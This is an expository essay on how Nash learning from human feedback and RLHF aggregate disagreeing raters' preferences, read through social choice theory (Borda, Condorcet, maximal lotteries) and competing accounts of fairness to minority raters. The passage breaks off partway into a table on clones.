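# Fairness to Minority Raters in Nash Learning from Human Feedback

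## How raters' comparisons become a training target

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a method for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's judgements of their answers. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* as an alternative to the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both methods start by having people pick the better of two answers. RLHF converts these choices into a score for each answer, then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. NLHF uses no score and instead trains the model towards a way of answering to which no alternative would be preferred more than half the time by a randomly drawn person.

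Raters, the people who make the comparisons, often disagree, and only partly because of carelessness. A model that everyone shares still has to give an answer, so each method contains a rule for settling disagreements, whether or not its designers meant to choose one. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision, has names for these rules and many results about them. We can use its vocabulary to ask how NLHF affects a group of raters who want something different from the rest.

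### Comparisons, rewards and RLHF

Training starts from a reference model, a language model that already writes fluent text and has usually learned to imitate example answers. A rater sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, and marks the response they prefer. The developer stores the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one as a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$. Some projects ask raters to rank several responses, then split the ranking into pairs. For a given prompt, $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of all raters who prefer response $y$ to response $y'$, which is also the probability that a rater drawn at random prefers $y$.

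The triple leaves out who the rater was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. In their hypothetical example, a company builds an assistant for American high school students applying to college and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. RLHF then trains the assistant to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on it.

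To get from comparisons to a score, RLHF fits a reward model, which assigns one number $r(x,y)$ to each response. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the Elo ratings of chess players:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards predict an even split. A lead of about 1.1 predicts that 75% of raters prefer the response with the higher reward. Developers choose the rewards that minimise

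$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\Big),$$

where each term measures how surprising the rater's choice is under the current rewards. A term shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. When raters disagree about a pair, some terms push the gap up and others push it down, and on that pair alone the loss is lowest where the predicted split equals the real one.

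Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of this literature, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that the procedure treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. The fitted gap is the same whether a 75% share comes from three quarters of raters who are sure of their choice or from a whole population that leans the same way but wavers.

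In its second stage RLHF trains a policy $\pi$, meaning a language model considered as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and a larger $\beta$ reduces the penalty for moving away. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$.

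The exponential can greatly amplify a close vote. Suppose 51% of raters prefer A to B and 49% prefer B, so the fitted reward gap is 0.04. Training raises the odds of A against B by 4% when $\beta = 1$, but multiplies them by about 55 when $\beta = 100$. In the limit where the reference model has no influence, the policy always gives the response with the highest reward, however small its lead.

### The voting rule inside the reward

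With only two responses, the highest reward goes to the one that more raters prefer. With three or more, a single number per response has to reconcile several head-to-head results, and it is less obvious which response comes out on top. The answer is a voting rule that bears the name of the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda score of a response is the average share of raters who prefer it to an alternative drawn at random:

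$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

Suppose the developer knows the true share for every pair, and the reward model can give each response any number independently of the others. Then minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss ranks the responses by Borda score: $r(y) > r(y')$ if and only if $\mathrm{Borda}(y) > \mathrm{Borda}(y')$.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss its derivative with respect to each reward is zero, and for a response $y$ this condition rearranges to

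$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

The left side is the actual average win rate of $y$, which is its Borda score, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for it. The right side depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$ and increases with $r(y)$, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

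A minimum may not exist. For example, if every rater prefers one response to all the others, raising that response's reward always lowers the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large rewards and show that the rewards still rank responses by Borda score. They also introduced the theorem to the discussion of RLHF, though Halpern and colleagues trace the equation above to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

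*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of this averaging with five raters who compare three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. On average, red wins 70% of its comparisons with the other colours, blue wins 60% and green wins 20%, so red gets the highest reward. The Bradley-Terry fit for these five raters gives the following percentages.

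| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first colour | Share the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |

The fitted rewards reproduce every colour's average win rate but get each individual comparison wrong. They even rank red above blue, although raters prefer blue by three to two.

Blue also beats green by three to two. A response that a majority prefers to each of the others, taken one at a time, is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet. The Borda rule can pass over a Condorcet winner, as it does here with blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this as a failure of RLHF, because the trained model ignores what most raters want. But red is the favourite of the two outnumbered raters and the second choice of everyone else, whereas blue is the colour those two like least. The Borda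 rule favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that divide people, which in this case helps the smaller group.

Real training also departs from the theorem's assumptions in ways that affect minorities. A reward model is a single neural network, so it cannot adjust the reward of one response without changing the rewards of others. Halpern and colleagues review a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward restricted to a linear function of fixed features can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. They also report that many prominent deployments replace the raters' labels on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model. The reward then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the colour example this would put blue first, and the data would not distinguish a group that loses a contest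 by 49 to 51 from one that loses it by 1 to 99. Elections also have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous range of responses, and that range shifts during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Dai and Fleisig with identifying this mismatch.

### The preference model and its game

NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates $P(y \succ y')$. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model instructed to choose between two answers, then training it further on the raters' comparisons. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible output for each pair is the share of raters who prefer the first response. Because each pair has its own estimate, the model can record that 60% of raters prefer blue to red and that all of them prefer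 red to green without having to place the colors on a single scale.

A Borda score depends on which alternatives are in the pool. In the colour example, blue has a higher reward than red when green is left out, but a lower one when green is included, even though no rater has changed their mind about red and blue. The 60% share for blue over red is the same in both cases. Munos and colleagues therefore expect a preference model to depend much less than a reward model on how developers sampled the responses, though some dependence remains with finite data.

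Without scores there is nothing to maximise directly, so NLHF needs another definition of a good policy. It compares whole policies. Let each of two policies write a response to the same prompt, and ask how often a random rater prefers the response from $\pi$:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

NLHF then looks for the policy that does best against its most dangerous rival:

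$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This describes a game in which one player chooses $\pi$ and receives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, while the other chooses $\pi'$ and receives $P(\pi' \succ \pi)$. A rater has to choose one response or the other, so the two payoffs always add up to 1, and one player's gain is the other's loss. For a single prompt, one can put the shares into a square matrix $P$, with a half on the diagonal, where each response is compared with itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes the constant sum as $P + P^\top = \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where the right-hand side is the matrix whose entries are all 1. The game is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same set of policies, and if they swap policies they swap payoffs.

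Symmetry fixes the value of the game at one half. Whatever policy the first player picks, the second can copy it and hold the result to an even split, so no policy can guarantee more than $\tfrac12$. The first player can copy the second in the same way, so no opponent can hold the first player's best reply below $\tfrac12$. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 closes the gap between these two facts. In a constant-sum game of this kind, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold them. Hence some policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

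$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi') \ge \tfrac12 \quad\text{for every rival policy } \pi'.$$

If both players use $\pi^*$, neither can gain by switching, and that makes it a Nash equilibrium. This is the equilibrium policy.

Developers approach the Nash equilibrium by training the model against versions of itself. In each round, the model and an opponent built from its current or earlier states each write a response, and the model's reward is the preference model's estimate of how likely raters are to prefer its response. In practice, developers also add a penalty for diverging from the reference model, which changes the game and its equilibrium.

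### Cycles and maximal lotteries

When a Condorcet winner exists, the equilibrium policy gives that response every time, so in the colour example it always answers blue. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. For example, raters might split into three equal groups, where the first ranks red over blue over green, the second ranks green over red over blue, and the third ranks blue over green over red. Two thirds of raters then prefer red to blue, two thirds prefer blue to green, and two thirds prefer green to red, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox.

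RLHF has nothing to go on here. All three colours have a Borda score of one half and therefore equal rewards, and whichever colour gains a slight edge through chance in training will tend to take over. The equilibrium policy, by contrast, has a definite answer. The way to find it is through the majority margin, the share of raters who prefer one response minus the share who prefer the other:

$$M(y,y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y).$$

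In the cycle, every margin between two different colours is either $+\tfrac13$ or $-\tfrac13$. Suppose a policy answers red, blue and green with probabilities $p_R$, $p_B$ and $p_G$. Against a rival that always answers red, its expected margin is $(p_G - p_B)/3$, since green beats red and red beats blue. An unbeatable policy must therefore have $p_G \ge p_B$. Similarly, being unbeatable against a rival that always answers blue requires $p_R \ge p_G$, and against one that always answers green, $p_B \ge p_R$. Together, these conditions imply that each colour has probability one third.

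Voting theorists call a policy like this a maximal lottery: a probability distribution over the candidates whose expected majority margin against any other distribution is at least zero. On a single prompt, with a finite set of responses and no pull towards a reference model, the equilibrium policy of NLHF and the maximal lottery are the same thing. Because the two shares in a comparison add up to 1, the margin is just a rescaled share, $M(y,y') = 2P(y \succ y') - 1$. Averaging over the responses of two policies gives

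$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[M(y,y')\big] = 2P(\pi \succ \pi') - 1.$$

The left side is at least zero exactly when $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is at least one half, so a distribution that meets one condition against every rival also meets the other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give this argument in matrix form and show that the result still holds when indifferent raters pick at random between the two responses. It also holds for many prompts at once if the policy can set its probabilities for each prompt separately.

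According to Halpern and colleagues, Germain Kreweras introduced the rule in a 1965 paper and Peter Fishburn developed it systematically in 1984. Others later rediscovered it independently. In machine learning it reappeared as the "von Neumann winner" in work on dueling bandits, problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. Munos and colleagues arrived at the same rule from game theory in their 2023 preprint on NLHF, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues made the connection with maximal lotteries explicit in 2025. Later work that builds on this includes *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), which studies networks of learning agents in which a maximal lottery emerges although nobody set it as the target.

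Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested whether training can reach the lottery. They asked Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters, for its favourite colour, and generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated raters for each pattern of preferences. With the five raters described above, RLHF produced a model that almost always answered red, while a method from the NLHF family produced one that almost always answered blue. With the three-way cycle, the NLHF-style model gave each colour about a third of the time, and the RLHF model answered only green. These results closely match the theory, but the test was an easy one, with one prompt, three one-word answers and no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

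### Two claims about diversity

Munos and colleagues see an advantage in NLHF because its equilibrium may fit the diversity of human preferences better than the policy that maximises a reward. They limit the claim to "some situations" and support it with a constructed example in which three types of rater produce a majority cycle. Their experiments used another language model to judge text summaries and did not test the claim.

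Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, warn that training on the average preference of all raters can be unfair to minorities when preferences vary widely. The preference model in NLHF is such an average. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to the equilibrium itself. Suppose there are only two responses, and 51% of raters prefer one while 49% prefer the other. The majority's choice is then a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy always gives it, and the 49% never see the response they prefer. RLHF does the same without regularisation towards the reference model. Kim and colleagues conclude that neither method guarantees a policy that reflects the make-up of the rater population.

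Each side is right about its own example, because one example has a majority cycle and the other has a Condorcet winner. The two sides still disagree about which pattern raters' preferences usually follow, and about whether a fair policy must give each group a share of the responses.

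## What fair treatment of a minority could mean

Whether a policy wrongs 49% of raters by always siding with the other 51% depends on what a developer owes a group of raters. It might owe them votes that count as much as anyone else's, or a share of the responses proportional to their numbers. Or it might owe the most to whichever group the model serves worst, or owe people the greatest benefit on average. Social choice theory studies both the properties of voting systems and the ranking of outcomes by social welfare, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. A vote shows which of two responses a rater prefers, but judging benefit also requires knowing how much the difference matters to her.

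These ideas differ widely even on a single prompt. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to explain a grandparent's death to a young child, and there are two well-written responses, one secular and one religious. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer the secular response and 40 the religious one. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the secular response.

### Equal votes

The share $P(y \succ y')$ gives raters equal votes if each of the $n$ raters adds the same amount to it:

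$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,y \succ_i y'\,],$$

where the term for rater $i$ is 1 if she prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise. Real datasets often fall short of this. A rater who labels a thousand pairs has a hundred times the weight of one who labels ten, unless the developer corrects for it. *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in learning from preferences, mentions this dominance of high-volume raters as a pattern in RLHF.

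The usual argument from equal votes to majority rule relies on a theorem in Kenneth May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). May proved that, for choices between two options, only majority rule meets four conditions. The rule must always produce a result, which may be a tie. It must ignore who cast which vote (anonymity) and treat the two options alike (neutrality). If an option is winning or tied and one voter changes her vote in its favour, that option must win outright (positive responsiveness).

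The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. When the numbers are equal, swapping the names of the options leaves the count unchanged, so by neutrality the result must be a tie. Suppose one option leads by three votes. If three of its supporters had abstained, the result would have been a tie. When their votes are added back one at a time, positive responsiveness means that the option wins with the first vote and keeps winning with the other two.

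Majority rule has moral appeal because no voter and no option starts with an advantage. In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, Amar (1984) notes another attraction, that every decision leaves more winners than losers, but adds that this is little comfort to a group that loses nearly every time.

However, May assumed that a rule picks a definite winner or declares a tie, whereas a language model can give different responses with different probabilities. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, argues that this assumption excludes lotteries without giving a reason, and that a lottery can satisfy the intuitions behind the four conditions. If a share $x$ of raters prefers the secular response, consider the policies

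$$p = \frac{x^k}{x^k + (1-x)^k}, \qquad k > 0.$$

Each of these rules ignores the raters' identities, treats the responses alike, and gives a response a higher probability when it gains votes. With 60% support, the secular response appears 60% of the time when $k=1$, 69% when $k=2$ and 98% when $k=10$. As $k$ grows without limit, the rule approaches majority rule. Giving raters equal votes therefore permits a 100/0 output on this prompt but doesn't require it.

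### A proportional share

A stronger standard is that a group's share of the output should match its share of the raters. If $Y_g$ is the set of responses that group $g$ likes best, and $w_g$ is the group's size, a policy meets the standard when

$$\pi(Y_g) \ge w_g \quad\text{for every group } g.$$

On the parent's prompt, this leaves only a 60/40 split. A simple way to achieve it is to draw one rater at random and give the response she likes best, a procedure social choice theorists call random dictatorship. Amar proposed the same procedure for electing legislators. Citizens would vote as usual, an official would draw one ballot at random, and a candidate with 60% of the votes would have a 60% chance of winning the seat. Saunders extends the idea to decisions that a group makes directly.

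Saunders illustrates his case for proportionality with a town where three quarters of the people care only about costs and one quarter care about beauty. They face four decisions on matters such as pollution and tree planting. Majority rule gives all four to the majority. Tossing a coin each time gives each side two on average, which Saunders also finds unfair, since the minority has only a quarter of the people. A proportional lottery gives the minority one on average.

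Behind this lies a general theory of fairness that the philosopher John Broome developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have claims to a good that nobody can divide, Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, explains, Broome recommends a weighted lottery as a substitute. If $c_i$ is the strength of person $i$'s claim, her chance of receiving the good should be

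$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

Whether this principle implies 60/40 depends on what the raters have a claim to. Suppose each has an equal claim to see her favourite response. A coin toss then treats their claims equally, because it gives all 100 raters the same 50% chance, whatever the sizes of the two groups. Saunders discusses a parallel case from the philosopher John Taurek, who would toss a coin to decide between saving one person's life and saving five others. T. M. Scanlon replied that the additional people could reasonably reject a procedure in which their presence makes no difference.

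Saunders supports proportionality for a different reason. He argues that people in a democracy are owed an equal say, which need not bring equal satisfaction. Random dictatorship gives every rater a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding the response, which produces the 60/40 split. The case for a proportional share is therefore strongest if we think of raters as participants in a decision, and weaker if we think of them as customers waiting for a service. Commercial raters don't fit either description well, since they are often neither voters nor the model's eventual users.

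A proportional share also does not reward compromise. Suppose a third response offers the parent both explanations, and every rater finds it 70% as good as their favourite and the other group's favourite worthless. Random dictatorship never produces the compromise, because nobody ranks it first. Raters then get an average of 52% of the benefit of their favourite, whereas the compromise would give each of them 70%. The equilibrium policy of NLHF does not choose the compromise either, because 60% of raters prefer the secular response.

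Saunders acknowledges a version of this problem in politics, where a group with some chance of getting everything it wants has less reason to compromise. He replies that some compromises please nobody, such as a budget too small to finish the project it funds. A response that hedges between two views of death might also please nobody. But language models can often write a better compromise than a committee can, so the objection is stronger here than in politics.

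### Priority to the worst-served group

Fairness in Broome's sense concerns how people fare relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his remark that if all candidates get the same amount of a good, they have received perfect fairness, even if that amount is nothing. A chatbot that refused to answer the parent would meet this condition but help nobody. To rule out such cases, we need a standard that also includes how well people do.

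Write $u_g(y)$ for the benefit that a member of group $g$ gets from response $y$. The max-min rule chooses the policy under which the worst-served group does as well as possible:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u_g(y)\big].$$

Suppose each group values the response it welcomes at 1 and the other response at 0. If $p$ is the probability of the response secular raters welcome, their expected value is $p$ and that of religious raters is $1-p$. The smaller of these is largest at $p = \tfrac12$, so each response is given half the time.

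John Rawls gave the best-known argument for this kind of priority in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. Since any of them might have to live in the worst position, Rawls thought they would choose principles that make that position as good as possible. The economist Amartya Sen suggested breaking ties between policies that serve the worst-off group equally well by choosing the one that does best for the next group up, and so on. A count of votes doesn't show who is poor, but in his Nobel lecture Sen (1999) lists the measurement of poverty, alongside majority rule, among the questions that social choice theory can help answer.

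Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions and people's prospects over a lifetime. Applying his principle to one chatbot response is a stretch, though less so for a widely used model that serves the same people badly on many prompts.

The max-min rule also ignores how many raters are in each group. If 99 raters preferred the secular response and one preferred the religious one, it would still give each response a 50% chance, as Taurek's coin would. A developer who uses the rule has to decide which sets of raters count as groups, because it gives every group as much protection as the largest.

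A less obvious difficulty in comparing how well off the groups are is choosing the starting point. Suppose the choice of response matters three times as much to religious raters as to secular ones. If the unwelcome response leaves both groups at 0 and the welcome one takes secular raters to 1 and religious raters to 3, the max-min rule gives the secular response 75% of the time, because secular raters gain less from each welcome response. If instead the welcome response leaves both groups at 0 and the unwelcome one leaves secular raters at -1 and religious raters at -3, the secular response falls to 25%, even though the stakes are the same. Someone has to judge whether an unwelcome response withholds a benefit or does harm, because comparisons between responses contain no information about that.

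### The greatest average benefit

Utilitarians would choose the policy with the highest average benefit across all raters:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_g w_g\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u_g(y)\big].$$

Utilitarians argue that a benefit is worth the same whoever receives it, so nobody should give up a larger total for a particular distribution. The economist John Harsanyi reached this conclusion from a thought experiment much like Rawls's. He reasoned that someone with an equal chance of being each member of society would want the average benefit to be as high as possible. Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about how cautious such a person would be.

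Let $s_S$ and $s_R$ be the stakes of a secular and a religious rater, meaning how much better her preferred response is for her than the other one. Up to a constant, the average benefit is

$$0.6\,p\,s_S + 0.4\,(1-p)\,s_R.$$

This is linear in $p$, so a lottery is never better than both fixed policies. The best policy always gives the secular response if $s_R < 1.5\,s_S$ and always gives the religious response if $s_R > 1.5\,s_S$. The starting points that caused trouble for the max-min rule make no difference here, but someone still has to compare the size of different people's stakes.

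Choosing the policy with the greatest average benefit can protect a minority better than any vote. In the Pell Grant example, a policy of mentioning the grant could easily have the greatest average benefit, because the few students who depend on the grant have so much at stake. But when everyone has the same amount at stake, the smaller group gets nothing.

The table shows the results for the parent's prompt when both groups care equally. It uses majority rule to represent equal votes, although equal votes also permit other outputs.

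| Standard | Secular / religious output | Chance that a religious rater's favourite appears | Same chance, averaged over all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, by majority rule | 100 / 0 | 0% | 60% |
| Proportional share | 60 / 40 | 40% | 52% |
| Priority to the worst-served | 50 / 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Greatest average benefit | 100 / 0 | 0% | 60% |

When a proportional share replaces majority rule, the minority gains 40 percentage points and the average rater loses eight. Moving from there to 50/50 gives the minority ten more points, and the average rater loses another two. Whether either change is worth making is a moral question that more data can't answer. *Whose?* warns designers against treating fairness as an optimisation problem with one correct solution, since several reasonable requirements can be impossible to meet together.

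### Before and after the draw

The figures so far are probabilities, but the parent sees only one response. If she is religious, a 60/40 policy gives her the secular one more often than not. Philosophers distinguish fairness *ex ante*, before the draw, from fairness *ex post*, after it. Amar relies on Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which a fair procedure makes its result fair, whatever it is. Saunders likewise accepts that an unlucky minority might lose every draw, but he argues that it has a real chance each time, which majority rule does not give it.

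The economist Peter Diamond used this difference in 1967 to criticise Harsanyi. Suppose two people would benefit equally from a good that only one can have. Tossing a coin for it produces the same average benefit as simply giving it to the first person, but it also gives the second person a chance, and most people think this matters. Some of Broome's critics agree, but would use a lottery only to choose between outcomes that are equally fair in themselves.

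The max-min rule changes its verdict depending on when we apply it. Before the draw, it prefers 50/50 to 100/0. After the draw, one side has the response it wanted and the other has nothing, so the relevant quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\min_g u_g(y)\big],$$

and this is zero for every mixture of the two responses. Adding the compromise from earlier raises it to 0.7. Someone who cares about results after the draw therefore has a reason to look for better responses, where someone who cares only about chances might stop at a fair lottery.

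A chatbot also differs from an election because it can give each user a different response, whereas one candidate has to represent the whole district. This weakens the case for drawing lots. Suppose 1,000 parents send the prompt, in the same proportions as the raters. A 60/40 policy satisfies 360 of the 600 secular parents and 160 of the 400 religious ones. It gives the secular response to 240 religious parents and the religious response to 240 secular parents, so swapping their responses would satisfy all 480. Broome's lottery is for goods that cannot be divided, but here the developer could give each parent the response they prefer if the model had information about what each parent wanted.

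Halpern and colleagues describe several ways of using this freedom. A system can show more than one response, write a statement that people with different views can accept, or follow a preference the user has expressed. They also caution that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. When the model has no information about the user, sampling at least produces a range of responses over repeated use.

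Repetition also makes it less likely that one person always loses. If a religious user sends ten contested prompts and has an independent 40% chance each time of getting the response she prefers, the probability that she never gets it is about 0.6%. If she asks only one important question, that probability is 60%. Asking it again may not help her much, since two independent draws give opposite responses 48% of the time, and a user who receives both may reasonably doubt the model's advice.

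Taking turns would remove the luck. Saunders imagines eight people making eight decisions, with the same five always outvoting the other three. Under majority rule the five get their way eight times each and the three never do, for a total of 40. If the larger group instead made five of the decisions and the smaller group three, the total would be 34, but everyone would have some say. Saunders doubts that turn-taking would work in politics, because groups change and each would try to have its turn when an important decision came up. A chatbot operator has more control over the schedule. But if it rotates responses across all users, it can't promise any one of them a fair share, and if it rotates them separately for each user, it has to keep track of what each has already seen.

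The operator can also undo a lottery by accident. If it sets the model to choose the most probable words instead of sampling, a 60/40 policy gives the same answer every time, usually the majority's.

### Responses that should have no share

If 30% of raters prefer a response saying that antibiotics cure flu, a proportional policy would misinform 30% of the people who ask. This is a serious objection to giving every group a proportional share, and Saunders concedes it in advance. He recommends lottery voting for conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible, and excludes purely factual disputes, such as the height of Everest.

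Condorcet's jury theorem gives a different argument for majority rule on factual prompts. If raters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a large majority is very likely to be right. With 101 raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a randomly drawn rater. Here it makes sense to treat disagreement as noise around a common truth, as RLHF does for all prompts. But if most people share a misconception, a larger panel is more likely to endorse it, and developers need evidence or expert judgement instead of a vote.

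A lottery also gives extremists a chance, which raises a related worry about harmful responses. Saunders considers the Ku Klux Klan and offers three replies. The most important is that the Klan's policies are wrong because they are unjust, and would be just as wrong with majority support. Courts can therefore strike out unjust options under any voting rule and leave the lottery to choose among the rest. He also suggests requiring a minimum level of support, perhaps 10%, and hopes that people would vote more responsibly if any ballot could decide the result.

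The first reply applies well to language models, because a developer can exclude dangerous responses before counting anyone's preferences. Requiring a minimum level of support is much cruder, because it would exclude a harmless religious group with 5% of raters but admit a harmful preference that 30% share. There is little reason to think that raters cast protest votes.

A developer who excludes a response must still decide how to count the raters who preferred it. Suppose 50% of raters prefer response A, 30% prefer B and 20% prefer a response that the developer has ruled out. If the developer drops those last raters, A gets 62.5% and B gets 37.5%. If the developer instead counts their second choice, and that is B, A and B get 50% each. Only the second method keeps votes equal, because raters whose first choice was excluded still have a vote.

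Someone also has to decide what belongs on the excluded list. Amar describes how American judges who protect minorities must explain why the poor qualify for special concern and burglars do not. He thinks lottery voting has the advantage of reducing the need for such decisions, and Saunders's filter partly loses this advantage. *Whose?* draws on Sen's distinction between preferences about one's own affairs and "nosy" preferences about other people's. A rater may choose the religious response because she would want it for her own child, or because she wants no child to hear the secular one. Her vote is the same in both cases, so the developer would have to ask for her reasons. Some nosy preferences are also justified, such as most people's preference that a chatbot refuse to help a stranger build a bomb.

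Many prompts mix facts with values. People who disagree about capital punishment may differ on the factual question of whether it deters murder and on how to weigh justice against mercy. Saunders suggests that such questions can have a range of reasonable answers, with none uniquely correct. On his view, it might be reasonable to keep the death penalty for homicide but not for shoplifting. A developer could separate facts from values within a single response by requiring every version to fit the evidence on deterrence and giving groups a share of influence only over how the response weighs the values.

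## What the equilibrium guarantees to every rater

The standards in the previous section depend on what each group gets from a policy. Voting theorists more often judge the rule that produces the policy. They list axioms, which are conditions a fair rule should meet, and work out which rules meet them, as May did for majority rule. This approach gives an unusually strong defence of NLHF's equilibrium policy. On a single prompt, the policy is a maximal lottery, and maximal lotteries meet two attractive axioms that no reasonably decisive rule can both meet without randomness.

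### Equal weight and unanimity

The equilibrium satisfies the anonymity axiom. It depends on the raters only through the shares $P(y \succ y')$, so nothing would change if two raters swapped preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that maximal lotteries satisfy participation, so no rater can get a better result by abstaining.

The equilibrium satisfies unanimity, also called Pareto efficiency, which requires that the policy never give response B if every rater prefers response A to it. Suppose an equilibrium policy sometimes gave B, and a rival policy copied it but gave A wherever the original would give B. An exact copy would tie with the original. Switching from B to A never loses votes, because anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to it, and it gains votes when the original gives B. The rival would therefore win more than half the time, which is impossible against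 an equilibrium policy.

The Borda rule also satisfies unanimity, so RLHF would too if its reward model could score every response independently, but real reward models can't. Suppose the reward has to be a linear function of a response's length, and every rater ranks a 200-word response first, a 100-word response second and an 1,100-word response last. The longest response has the most influence on the fit, and under the Bradley-Terry loss the reward falls by about 0.36 per 100 words. The 100-word response therefore gets the highest reward, although every rater prefers the 200-word one.

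Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that linear rewards can reverse a unanimous preference. As Halpern and colleagues restate it, the proof covers any loss that can fall below its value at a reward gap of zero and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. All the comparisons share the same few parameters, so the fitted reward can reverse a pair on which everyone agrees when other pairs affect the total loss more. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer reward models.

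NLHF avoids this problem only if its preference model estimates the shares accurately. That model is also a network with shared parameters and can misjudge a unanimous pair. Even with accurate estimates, unanimity helps a minority only when all the other raters agree with it.

### Merging groups of raters

Suppose a developer collects comparisons in Brazil and in India, and the same policy is an equilibrium for each set of raters. Population consistency requires that it also be an equilibrium for the two sets combined. If Brazilian raters make up a share $\lambda$ of the total, the expected margin of $\pi^*$ over any rival $\pi'$ is

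$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{Brazil}}] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{India}}].$$

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so the left side is too.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, motivate the axiom as a way to stop a central planner from manipulating the result through how they divide the electorate. Young and Levenglick showed in 1978 that no rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner can satisfy it without lotteries. The axiom applies only when the groups already accept the same policy. If Brazilian and Indian raters have different equilibria, it places no limit on how far the combined policy may favour one group.

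### Copies and paraphrases

A language model can express one answer in thousands of ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of an answer among sampled responses often reflects the sampling process as much as anyone's preferences. A fair rule should not reward a group because its favourite answer has many paraphrases.

Voting theorists call two responses clones if every rater ranks them next to each other. The definition refers only to rankings, so clones need not resemble each other. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) gives the example of two extremists from opposite sides whom all voters rank at the bottom.

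Suppose we add a clone to the three-way colour cycle, in which two-thirds majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red. The clone is a second wording of "red" that raters find exactly as good as the original. The table sums each response's win rates against all the others, which gives the same ranking as the Borda score.

| Response | Total win rate before | Total win rate after | Equilibrium probability before | Equilibrium probability after |
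|---|---|---|---|---|
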